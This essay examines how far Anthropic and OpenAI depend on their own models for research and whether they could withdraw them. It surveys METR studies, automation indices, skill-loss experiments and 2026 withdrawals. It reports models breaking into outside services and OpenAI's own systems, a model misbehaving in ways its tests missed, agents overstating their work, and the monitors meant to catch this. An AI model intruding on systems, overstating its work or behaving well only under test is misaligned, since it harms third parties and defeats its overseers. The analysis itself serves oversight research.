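METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough outside attempt to estimate how internal AI use affects the pace of progress. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined staff surveys and internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) and *AI Is Speeding Up the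 Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence was an index combining many benchmarks, on which the pace was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the increase, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of it.

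These estimates allow a rough calculation of how much Anthropic would slow down without AI. If its pace has risen from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 0.8 of that increase, its pace without AI would be 1.2, or 40% slower than now. METR would not have been surprised if the true current pace were closer to 1.3 or 3. If AI still accounts for 80% of the increase, the slowdown would be about 18% at the low end and 53% at the high end.

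This calculation probably understates the loss, because Anthropic's staff already had some help from AI during the earlier period. The loss would be larger still if they could no longer work as they did then. But even a company that lost half its pace would still develop models about as quickly as it did in 2025, which was fairly fast.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Some coverage also overstated the finding's scope. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, without saying that the finding covered only well-specified tasks, where one would expect AI to improve fastest.

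### How Anthropic measures automation

In September 2026 Anthropic introduced its R&D Automation Index, which uses a scale from the research organization Epoch AI to estimate how much of Anthropic's AI research and development Claude carries out. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) starts from O\*NET, a database that breaks about 1,000 American jobs into tasks and that economists use to study automation. O\*NET's descriptions are too broad for this purpose. For example, one task it lists for computer researchers, "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", could describe almost anything they do.

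Epoch AI made a more detailed list for frontier developers, with more than sixty tasks in six groups: deciding what to work on, designing the research, building code and datasets, running experiments and systems, analyzing results, and communicating them. Epoch AI then rated how far current AI automates each task.

| Level | Label | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | People do all of it |
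| 1 | Marginal | People do it, with AI occasionally useful for looking things up or polishing text |
| 2 | Assists | AI speeds up parts, while a person mostly drives and reviews everything |
| 3 | Collaborates | AI does large pieces under close direction, and a person joins them together |
| 4 | Leads | AI does most of the task from a general request, and a person supervises, corrects and approves |
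| 5 | Autonomous | AI does all of it, with little or no human involvement |

Anthropic calls these levels AL0 to AL5. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology news site, describes how the company applied them:

1. Anthropic sampled its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026, and extracted about 15,000 tasks involved in developing models.
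2. It sorted these into a hierarchy of 542 categories, of which 378 are at the most detailed level.
3. Claude investigated how staff carry out the tasks and how much of the work AI does.
4. A separate Claude model, acting as a judge, assigned the automation levels.

By this measure, Claude led about 26% of the work in August 2026. IT之家 reports that Claude led less than 1% in February, while a Reuters story carried by KSL, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, gives 1% for March. In August, more than 90% of the work was at the "collaborates" level or above, and none was fully autonomous.

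In judging whether Anthropic could stop using Claude, the difference between collaborating and leading may matter more than the difference between leading and full autonomy. Someone who combines pieces of Claude's work has to know how the task is done and could probably do it alone, though slowly, while someone who makes a general request and approves the result might not be able to. By that reasoning, more than 90% of Anthropic's research work would suffer without Claude, but the quarter that Claude leads is where the company would be most likely to find that nobody remembers how to do the work.

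The meaning of the 26% figure depends on how the index weights tasks. If Claude leads three of a team's ten categories of work, and those three used to take 5% of the team's time, counting categories equally gives 30%, while weighting them by the time people once spent gives 5%. The sample could also bias the result. Agents leave detailed records of their tasks, but researchers who settle a question over lunch leave none, so written records probably overrepresent Claude's work.

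Epoch AI calls its ratings "quite subjective" and describes the list as a first attempt based on published research and brainstorming. It also points out that the tasks might change. For instance, AI systems that work together may not need anyone to write a memo summarizing the results. A company could automate every task on an old list and still depend on people for new ones, or use AI for new work that the list doesn't cover.

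### Claude grading Claude

Using Claude to rate Claude's work is understandable with 15,000 tasks to examine, but the worry, as with Claude's review of the August risk report, is that both models share a mistake. Random errors would be fairly harmless. An agent that oversells its work, however, may record a task as finished when a person had to repair it afterwards. If both Claude models accept that record, the index will overstate Claude's role by listing it as leading a task that it only helped with. Having people rate a sample would catch some of these errors, but they would need to ask the staff who did the work rather than rely on the same records.

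This may be tolerable for tracking a trend, because a bias that stays about the same size couldn't make a flat trend look like a rise from 1% to 26% in six months. It would be a more serious problem if Anthropic came to distrust Claude, because the company would then need to know where it had relied on Claude, and its best record of that would be Claude's own work.

The same difficulty affects Anthropic's figures on how often Claude succeeds. A Claude judge reads records of coding sessions and counts a session as successful if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. But a session still looks like a success if the user accepts a flawed result and discovers the fault a week later.

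Anthropic also reports that for a year its staff have been correcting, redirecting or taking over from Claude less and less. This decline would occur if the models had improved or if employees had stopped checking closely. Both have probably happened to some extent, and it is hard to tell from the records how much each contributed.

### Hours, dollars and interventions at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures use in agents' running time and in money. By mid-August 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organization were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays per workday of human labor. Before June, their total running time was less than the total human working time.

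An hour of an agent's running time isn't equivalent to an hour of human work, so the ratio doesn't show that agents do three quarters of the research. An agent might do a person's day of work in ten minutes, or spend all night on an approach that a person would have abandoned after a few hours. And 3.1 workdays is about 25 hours, so one agent per researcher, running around the clock, would nearly reach that figure.

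Use is also very uneven. The median researcher, a category that includes managers and people who build infrastructure, used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, while the top tenth each used more than $7,000. A withdrawal would therefore disrupt some people's work far more than others'. Mid-August may also have been an unusual time to measure, since OpenAI had just restricted its newest model.

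At the start of 2026, the median OpenAI researcher used coding agents only modestly. Most of these researchers were doing similar jobs with little help from agents until recently, which is mildly reassuring about whether they could do so again. This will become less reassuring as they get used to working with agents and as OpenAI hires people who have never worked without them.

OpenAI also had an AI classifier judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and left out tasks whose outcome was unclear. Success rates generally rose from January to July. But in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had to intervene at least once. Anthropic's judge would not have counted those sessions as successes if the interventions were corrections, so the two companies' success rates aren't comparable.

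The agents needed people to intervene to finish the longer tasks, so OpenAI could not have done this work with agents alone. But people who can notice and correct an agent's mistakes still understand the task. If interventions became rare, the agents would look better, but it would be harder to judge whether people could still do the work without them.

### Choosing what to work on

High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the text that OpenAI's agents produced in August. That fraction could understate their role in planning, because planning doesn't take much text. A decision to cancel a project can fit in one sentence, while the project's code might run to thousands of lines. OpenAI does state separately that people set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

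Anthropic tested Claude's judgment more directly, using records of real research sessions from early 2026. It found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour, showed various models only the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. It chose Claude Mythos Preview's step 64% of the time, compared with 51% for Anthropic's best model from November 2025.

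The researcher was known to have chosen badly at these moments, so the choices were easy to beat. Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, and the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. People evidently still contribute a good deal to deciding what to try next, and they would keep that ability if Claude were no longer available.

Without their own models, developers would lose much of their ability to test ideas quickly. In a project Anthropic published in April 2026, Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, for about $18,000 of computing.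 The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and the scoring method. The result didn't carry over cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells, so it is better evidence of how fast agents can explore a well-defined question than of how much useful research they can replace.

### Review, debugging, support and monitoring

Besides writing code and running experiments, models now do much of the work that supports research, including reviewing changes, finding faults, answering staff questions and monitoring for problems.

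Anthropic ran its automated Claude reviewer on old code changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the claude.ai website. That is too few for it to replace human reviewers on its own, but they couldn't easily take over its work. An engineer who used to spend an hour a day reviewing colleagues' code would need eight hours to review eight times as much code at the same pace. If Anthropic also stopped using Claude to write code, there would be fewer changes and people could keep up with the reviews. Losing Claude only as a reviewer might therefore cause a worse backlog than losing it for both writing and reviewing code.

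The clearest evidence on debugging is that Claude took about two hours to find what was crashing Anthropic's training jobs, work that would normally take two to three days. People could do this work without Claude, but every crash would delay research longer.

OpenAI's figures on technical support are the most relevant to whether researchers could fall back on human help. Several teams used to hold office hours where researchers could get help with experiments that weren't working. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Posts also declined in one of the main internal channels where researchers ask other teams for help, and as far as OpenAI knows, the questions did not move to another channel run by people. Experiments per researcher reached a record high in August, so researchers probably had more problems to ask about.

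Fewer questions in a help channel are some evidence that people are becoming less ready to do this work themselves. If OpenAI took its agents away, researchers would go back to asking colleagues, who had been answering fewer questions and might not have seen the most recent problems because agents had solved them in private.

The damage so far looks repairable. The team that ended its office hours did so to spend the time improving its systems, so its members presumably still know those systems well and could restart the sessions within days. Rebuilding the informal help that people give one another would take longer. One Anthropic employee described work as having run on "a gift economy of small favors", and saw each request that now goes to Claude as "a lost bid for human collaboration".

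Monitoring training runs and experiments for faults is among the uses of agents that grew noticeably at OpenAI between January and August. The agents themselves are also monitored. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026, according to KSL. A system screens each action before an agent carries it out. That month it examined more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000.

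A second system at Anthropic examines what agents have already done. IT之家 reports that it flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks and sends the 50 or so with the highest priority, about one in 2,000, to human reviewers. People could read more, but far too few to take over the screening. If Anthropic stopped trusting its monitoring systems and had no comparable replacement, it would have to shut down most of its agents or let them run unmonitored, even if it had no complaint about the agents themselves.

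## Experiments on working with and without AI

Experiments can measure how people work without AI, whereas staff surveys rely on people imagining it. Researchers collect a set of tasks, randomly choose which ones people may use AI for, and compare how long the work takes. If the tasks without AI take 50% longer, someone who lost AI would probably take about 50% longer on similar work, at least at first. This is the closest anyone can come to measuring the effect of withdrawing AI without actually withdrawing it.

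The random choice matters because people normally decide for themselves when to use AI. An engineer who gives an agent the easy jobs and does the hard ones by hand will finish the agent's jobs sooner, even if the agent saves no time. Ordinary work records also don't show how long the same job would have taken without AI. METR (2026) had a language model read 5,305 transcripts of coding sessions by seven of its technical staff and estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed without AI. By these estimates, AI made the work anywhere from 1.5 to 13 times as fast, a range too wide to plan around. Epoch AI also used language models for such estimates, and treats its result as an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI, engineers would have built less or built something different instead of reproducing everything by hand.

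### METR's trial of early 2025 tools

In July 2025, Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR reported the best-known experiment of this kind in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. For this trial, METR recruited 16 experienced programmers who contribute to large open-source projects. On average, they had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had more than a million lines of code.

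Each programmer listed real tasks they wanted to do, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then decided at random, with equal odds, whether the programmer could use generative AI for each task. When AI was allowed, programmers could use any tool or none, and most used a code editor called Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid them $150 an hour, and they completed 246 tasks that took two hours on average.

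Tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI. By that measure, taking the tools away would have shortened their tasks by about 16%. The confidence interval for the slowdown was 2% to 39%, so it might have been trivial, but a large speedup for this group was very unlikely.

METR fixed the list of tasks beforehand, so writing more code could not by itself make AI look better. When the programmers could use AI, they wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour the work was forecast to take. A company that measured productivity by lines of code would have considered the tools a great success.

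Becker and colleagues found several likely causes of the slowdown. The programmers knew their code so well that AI had little to add, and the tools performed poorly on such large projects. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Screen recordings showed that, with AI, they spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and reviewing the output.

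Programmers have since switched to much more capable agents, so the 19% figure is out of date. The finding about familiarity may still be useful. People who know a codebase thoroughly would probably lose the least if a model were withdrawn, and they may be getting rarer at companies where a model writes most of the code.

### The gap between felt and measured uplift

Before they started, the programmers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they estimated that it had cut their time by 20%, when it had actually added 19%. They predicted fairly accurately which tasks would take longest, but they misjudged the effect of AI. The specialists METR consulted were wrong too. On average, 34 experts in economics predicted a saving of 39%, and 54 experts in machine learning predicted 38%.

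One possible explanation is that easier work feels faster. Some of the programmers said AI made their work easier, and an hour of watching a tool write code may seem shorter than an hour of writing it. But METR found no clear evidence that the programmers were accepting slower work because it was easier.

The gap is a good reason to discount staff estimates, such as the fourfold gain that Anthropic's researchers reported, but it doesn't show how much to discount them. It comes from 16 people using tools that are now old. When METR published its survey of 349 technical workers in May 2026, it knew of no other study that had both surveyed and timed the same people.

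Some answers to that survey also seemed exaggerated. Seven respondents gave at least two answers implying that AI had made their work ten or more times as valuable. METR could see public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the change. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. They knew about the earlier trial, which may have made them more accurate or just more cautious.

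The survey also asked what people would give up to keep their AI tools for a month, and the median answer was 29% of their salary. METR considers this weak evidence because the question was hypothetical, a language model had guessed the salaries, and employees don't receive most of the value of their own work. Still, the answer suggests many people expect to be much worse off without AI, and that expectation caused serious problems for METR's next experiment.

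### Programmers who would not work without AI

METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025 and reported the results the following February (METR, 2026). Ten of the original programmers returned and 47 new ones joined. They worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 codebases, and METR now paid them $50 an hour.

| Group | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval | Implied change if AI were taken away |
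|---|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 (16 people) | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer | 16% shorter |
| Returning programmers, late 2025 (10) | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer | 22% longer |
| New programmers, late 2025 (47) | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer | 4% longer |

In the last column, a task that takes 0.82 hours with AI and one hour without it is listed as taking 22% longer without it. Both of the later intervals include no effect, so these results alone don't establish that AI helped. METR still thinks, based on conversations with participants, that AI was probably speeding programmers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier. It considers the trial's data very weak evidence of the size of that increase, because the people and tasks most likely to show a benefit were missing.

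More programmers than before told METR that they didn't want to do half their work without AI, even if they were paid and could choose the tasks. Among those who took part in METR's experiment, 30% to 50% said they withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that each take two hours with AI. Without it, eight would still take two hours each, but the other two would take 20 hours each. The full list takes 20 hours with AI and 56 without. If the programmer keeps the two long tasks out of the trial, the remaining eight take 16 hours either way, and the researchers wrongly conclude that AI saves no time.

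Some programmers were also less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. People who worked on something else while an agent ran found it hard to say how long a task had taken. METR concluded that its estimates were probably a poor guide to the real effect and more likely to be too low than too high.

The refusals may be better evidence of dependence than the estimates. These programmers turned down paid work on their own projects to avoid doing half of it without AI. One compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

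But programmers who are used to working with AI can probably still work without it. The refusals show that they prefer to use it, and may overstate that preference, because METR had cut the pay by two thirds and some people probably left for that reason. Anyone who declined could also keep using AI as before, whereas engineers at a company that withdrew its model would have to find another job to do so. The trial is therefore good evidence that withdrawing a model would be unpopular, but weaker evidence that work would stop.

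METR has been reconsidering the design. It could run shorter, more intensive experiments, perhaps with higher pay, or give everyone the same fixed task. It could also assign each programmer to use AI for everything or for nothing, which would stop people from holding back particular tasks but would probably drive away even more of those who rely on AI. Such trials are likely to become more expensive as AI improves, because researchers have to pay for the extra hours people need without it.

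### Learning a new tool with AI

Whether people could take over from a model also depends on whether they are still learning how the company's systems work. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested how AI affects this kind of learning. Tamkin works at Anthropic, and Shen did the research as part of an Anthropic fellowship. They asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks using Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) that none of them had used before. A randomly chosen half had a chat assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that could write the complete solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz about the library without using AI.

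The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it 67%, according to Anthropic's summary. The gap is slightly smaller in the paper's figures, at 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. It was widest on debugging questions, probably because people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them. People with AI weren't significantly faster on average, but they all finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time.

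Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings and sorted most of the people with AI into six groups by how they used it.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
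| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly debug or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

People who used AI to understand the code scored about as well as those who worked without it, or better, and took only a few minutes longer than those who handed the whole task to the AI. But the groups were tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant. Those who asked about concepts may already have been more curious or better programmers, so telling everyone to work that way might not help as much as the table suggests.

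The experiment measured a failure to learn, which could affect experienced engineers too, because they have to learn each new system their company builds. Participants with seven or more years of experience also scored lower with AI. If an agent builds the system, perhaps nobody will learn it. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be larger with agents, which require less thought from the user than a chat assistant. Debugging is one of the skills a company would need most if it had to search for faults in code written by a model it distrusted.

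The tasks lasted at most 35 minutes and the quiz came straight afterwards. The gap might have closed or widened if people had used the library for a few weeks.

In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. About 25% still did so in the second, after stricter warnings. The researchers had to switch to a different recruitment platform, where they could check screen recordings. A company that withdrew a model might similarly have to block access to it, because asking staff to stop might not be enough.

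### Losing a skill one already had

Some of the evidence that experts can get worse at familiar work comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, and AI tools can help detect them. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied how well doctors did without this help after they had become used to it. Their study appeared in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, and Zhou (2025) reviewed it in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*.

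Four Polish centers introduced the AI tools at the end of 2021. Each colonoscopy was then randomly assigned to be done with or without AI, The Hospitalist reports, so doctors still did some unaided. The researchers compared more than 1,400 unaided colonoscopies from before and after the tools arrived. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% several months later, according to Hospital + Healthcare's *Does routine AI assistance erode endoscopy skills?* (2025). If the patients were similar, the doctors were missing about a fifth of the cases they would have caught before.

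However, the patients may not have been similar. The later patients were randomly assigned to have AI or not, but the centers didn't adopt the tools at random times. Anything else that changed over those months, such as the doctors' workload, could have lowered the detection rate. A comparison with centers that never adopted AI would have helped rule this out. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, the computer scientist Catherine Menon cautiously described the data as the first from real clinics that "might potentially indicate" a loss of skill.

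The researchers had expected experience to protect doctors, but detection rates fell more steeply at centers where they had started higher. That could mean skilled doctors are vulnerable too. But chance could produce the same pattern, because a center that has had an unusually good few months will tend to do worse afterwards whether or not it adopts AI.

Alternatively, the doctors may have kept their skill but paid less attention because they were used to a tool that would catch what they missed. Attention would probably recover faster than skill if the tool were permanently removed. The study can't distinguish lost skill from reduced attention, because the doctors were still using AI for some of their patients.

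Looking for adenomas is more like reviewing code or monitoring agents than writing code. An AI company would soon notice if its engineers were writing code more slowly, but it might not notice if its reviewers were missing more faults.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar result from a controlled experiment with logic puzzles. People solved puzzles alone, then with the option of asking for simulated AI help, then alone again. They asked more often when help was cheaper, and those who asked did worse once it was gone. But people again chose whether to ask, so some may have asked because they were already struggling.

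The effect may depend on who uses AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Among most users, those whose practice looked more AI-assisted improved more slowly, but there was no such link among users who had been on teams for elite student contests. AI companies presumably hire many such people, which is mildly encouraging. But contests that ban AI may select for people who kept practicing on their own while using it, and someone selected years ago may have changed habits since.

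Companies can't easily tell from their own records whether this is happening to their staff. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that records of AI use mostly show people applying skills they already have, and show much less about whether they are gaining new ones.

### From single tasks to a whole company

No published trial appears to have had a frontier developer's staff do their normal work without AI. In a 2024 trial at Google, which Becker and colleagues cite, engineers completed an assigned coding task about 21% faster with AI, but that was a single artificial task. Anthropic may have run an experiment that outsiders don't know about. Lorica points out that even METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems when it assessed the company.

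No one seems to have published a randomized trial with the agents programmers use now. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models are quickly getting better at the kinds of work involved in AI research, and that their abilities are becoming harder to measure. Losing AI would almost certainly reduce programmers' productivity more now than it would have in either of METR's trials, but no experiment shows how much more.

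The participants in METR's trials also went without AI for only one task at a time, usually for a few hours. That is too short for anyone to get back into practice or to run out of work that doesn't need AI. Their colleagues could carry on as usual. If a whole company lost its model, everyone would slow down at once, and colleagues would have less time to help one another. But managers could drop the least valuable projects, whereas a trial participant had to do the task as it stood. A company's loss could therefore be larger or smaller than the sum of the delays to its tasks.

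Like Anthropic's staff poll, these experiments all compare working with AI to working without it. Researchers could measure the effect of returning to the previous model by randomly assigning tasks to the old model or the new one. They would probably have less trouble finding volunteers, since few programmers would turn down paid work over having to use a model they were happy with three months earlier.

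## Cases in which a developer lost or withdrew a model

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each took some of their newest models out of use, in one case because of a government order. These episodes were not planned as experiments, and the companies published little about how their own staff coped. But some lasted for weeks, while participants in METR's trials spent only a few hours without AI. In most of the episodes, older models stayed available, a situation that no published trial appears to have tested.

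| Model | When | Who lost it | How long | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 2026 | All customers and Anthropic's foreign staff; other staff unclear | 19 days | Every other Claude model |
| OpenAI's long-running model | Probably before July 2026 | A limited group of staff | Not published | Not published |
| OpenAI's latest models in training | July 2026 | Researchers training them | Two weeks, but longer for the largest run | Smaller training runs and tests |
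| OpenAI's Astra | August 2026 | Researchers training it and experimenting on it, in part | At least 11 days | Other OpenAI models |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra | September 2026 | Customers who would have received it; staff unclear | Not released | GPT-6 Astra and smaller models |

### The June 2026 order at Anthropic

On June 12, the US government sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A US official confirmed that the letter came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The order used export controls, which normally limit sales of sensitive technology abroad, but it also covered foreign nationals in the United States, including Anthropic employees.

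The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it understood officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards that limit misuse of the model. Anthropic thought the jailbreak was minor and the order a misunderstanding, but it complied.

The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes that Anthropic disabled both models for all customers instead of trying to sort customers by nationality. It did so late that same evening, as Kahn reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026), so the whole process took less than seven hours. Customers kept access to every other Claude model, including Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic restored the two models on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing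 System* (2026).

Anthropic apologized to customers for the disruption but did not say what it cost. Kahn suggested that the order could make investors warier of the company's planned share offering. Anthropic filed for the offering in October.

This case shows that Anthropic can turn off its best models for everyone outside the company in an evening. But nobody at Anthropic had come to distrust these models, so we can't tell from this case how long the company would hesitate if it had uncertain evidence that a model was untrustworthy.

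### Whether Anthropic's own staff lost the models

The order named Anthropic's foreign employees, so they lost access to both models. It is unclear whether their American colleagues did too. Anthropic wrote at one point that it was disabling the models for all "customers" and at another that it was removing access for "all users", which may include its own staff.

Anthropic had less reason to cut off all its employees than all outside users. Employers generally know who their foreign employees are, so Anthropic could have blocked only them. Some employees presumably also needed to run Fable 5 to investigate the jailbreak.

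But blocking only some employees is harder when they all rely on the same automated systems. Under US law, giving a foreign national access to controlled technology can count as an export even if that person never leaves the country (a "deemed export"). Greenberg Traurig warns that this can include indirect use, where a company's systems automatically send an employee's requests to the restricted model.

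Suppose Anthropic's automated code reviewer ran on Mythos 5. Whenever a foreign employee proposed a change, the reviewer would have sent the code to a model that employee could not legally use. Anthropic could have sent those changes to a separate reviewer or moved the whole system to an older model. The second option is simpler, and it would also have affected American staff.

No report found so far describes an effect on Anthropic's internal work. The company's statement came out on the day of the order, too early to describe one. Kahn quotes Dean Ball, an AI policy expert who briefly served in the Trump administration, who speculated that safety-minded employees at Anthropic might welcome the order because it could slow AI development. No public evidence shows whether it slowed development at Anthropic during those 19 days.

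The suspension probably did no lasting damage. By Anthropic's own index, Claude led about 1% of the company's research and development in March, before the suspension, and about 26% in August, after it. However, these two measurements can't show whether the work suffered in June.

Staff may also have had a better fallback than customers did. The order named only two models, so it apparently did not cover Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's researchers thought in March had quadrupled their output. If the company was still running that model in June, even the foreign employees would have had to go back only to a model from a few months earlier.

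If the American staff did keep both models, Anthropic may have data that outside researchers would find very useful. It counts how much code each engineer merges, so it could check whether foreign employees' output changed differently from the Americans' after June 12. In an invented example, if the Americans merged 2% more code during the suspension than in the weeks before and the foreign employees merged 10% less, losing the newest models might account for a difference of about 12 percentage points.

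That comparison would be weaker evidence than a randomized trial, because foreign and American employees may do different jobs. But the government chose the date for reasons unrelated to anyone's projects, which removes one common source of error. The comparison would probably understate the loss, since Americans waiting on slower colleagues would have slowed down too. Anthropic does not appear to have published anything like this.

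### OpenAI's long-running model

The clearest case of a developer taking a model away from its own staff is OpenAI's pause of a model it had designed to work alone for very long periods. A limited group of employees was using the model under monitoring when it began to misbehave in ways the company's tests had missed.

OpenAI paused their access while it wrote new tests based on the failures, trained the model further and built a monitor that can halt a session and alert the user. OpenAI then replayed a small set of the tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access.

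OpenAI described this on July 20, several weeks after staff regained access to the model, so the pause probably began before July. The company has not published how long the pause lasted, what losses it caused or what staff used in the meantime.

The pause can't have disrupted much of OpenAI's work, because few people had the model and they had presumably managed without it until recently. It is better evidence that OpenAI is willing to give up a valuable model for a while. The model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry, so the company could reasonably have wanted to keep it running.

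However, OpenAI was responding to things the model had plainly done. A company with only a vague suspicion would find it harder to decide whether to pause a model and when to end the pause. OpenAI restored access after the safeguards did well on replays of known failures. That is sensible if the problem is that the model is too persistent, but it would be much less reassuring if the company worried that the model behaved well only because it recognized a test.

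### The July shutdown at OpenAI

OpenAI's largest interruption came after its models broke into the systems of five services in July, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI then paused some aspects of training for two weeks.

OpenAI's first steps were broader than that pause. On July 20, after discovering that agents had also compromised its own research systems, it shut down its container service, which provides the separate compartments where models run code during training. It also stopped running its most advanced models on its research computers for any work that let them run code or use tools that could reach the internet, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

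OpenAI restored a more limited way of running code "fairly quickly", then reviewed the affected work item by item to decide what could safely resume. The two-week pause applied to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results, but only for the latest models that OpenAI intended to release. Smaller training runs and tests continued. OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold on August 18, four weeks after the shutdown.

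OpenAI says the new security work brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gives no figure for either. It estimates that the monitoring it introduced uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. The monitoring continues to use this extra computing power after the work resumes.

Under the new monitoring, OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the activity looks like a breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are supposed to pause the activity.

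This rule is strict because it requires a pause even when the evidence is unclear. But it applies to a single activity, such as one training run, and pausing one run is much less disruptive than withdrawing a model from the whole company. OpenAI has not reported how often its teams have used the rule or whether they have always followed it.

OpenAI stopped some uses of its models in July, but recovering from the incident led it to rely on them more for security. The monitoring system passes possible problems to a series of increasingly powerful automated investigators, and OpenAI is using its models to attack its own defenses to find weaknesses. It expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models.

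OpenAI's staff could probably still use coding agents for their ordinary work throughout this period. The restrictions the company describes apply to its research computers and training runs, and it does not mention taking agents away from employees. By mid-August, its researchers' agents were running for more than three workdays per human workday, which would be hard to explain if staff had just lost access to them.

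### Where the computing power went in August

On August 7, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that Astra, later released as GPT-6 Astra, might have cyberattack abilities that the company's policy for severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, defines as critical. OpenAI required researchers to move their work on Astra to more secure computers, and much of that work had to stop until it was moved.

According to figures OpenAI published, the number of its chips assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the following week, while the number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%. The rise made up for about 85% of the fall.

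OpenAI did not publish Astra's share of the total, but these three figures are enough to calculate it. If *a* is the share of chips that Astra had beforehand, then Astra lost 0.592*a* and the other models gained 0.172(1 − *a*). The gain was 85% of the loss:

0.172(1 − *a*) = 0.85 × 0.592*a*

This gives *a* ≈ 0.255, so Astra had about a quarter of the chips before the restrictions. For every 100 chips that OpenAI was using for this work, the change looked like this:

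| Models | Before | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Astra-class | 25.5 | 10.4 |
| All others | 74.5 | 87.3 |
| Total | 100 | 97.7 |

The total fell by only about 2%, or by between 1% and 3% if "about 85%" could mean anything from 80% to 90%.

These figures cover chips that OpenAI used for reinforcement learning, meaning training models and running experiments on them. They don't cover employees' use of a model as a tool. They would therefore include a researcher's switch from training Astra to training another model, but not a switch from Astra to an older model for writing code.

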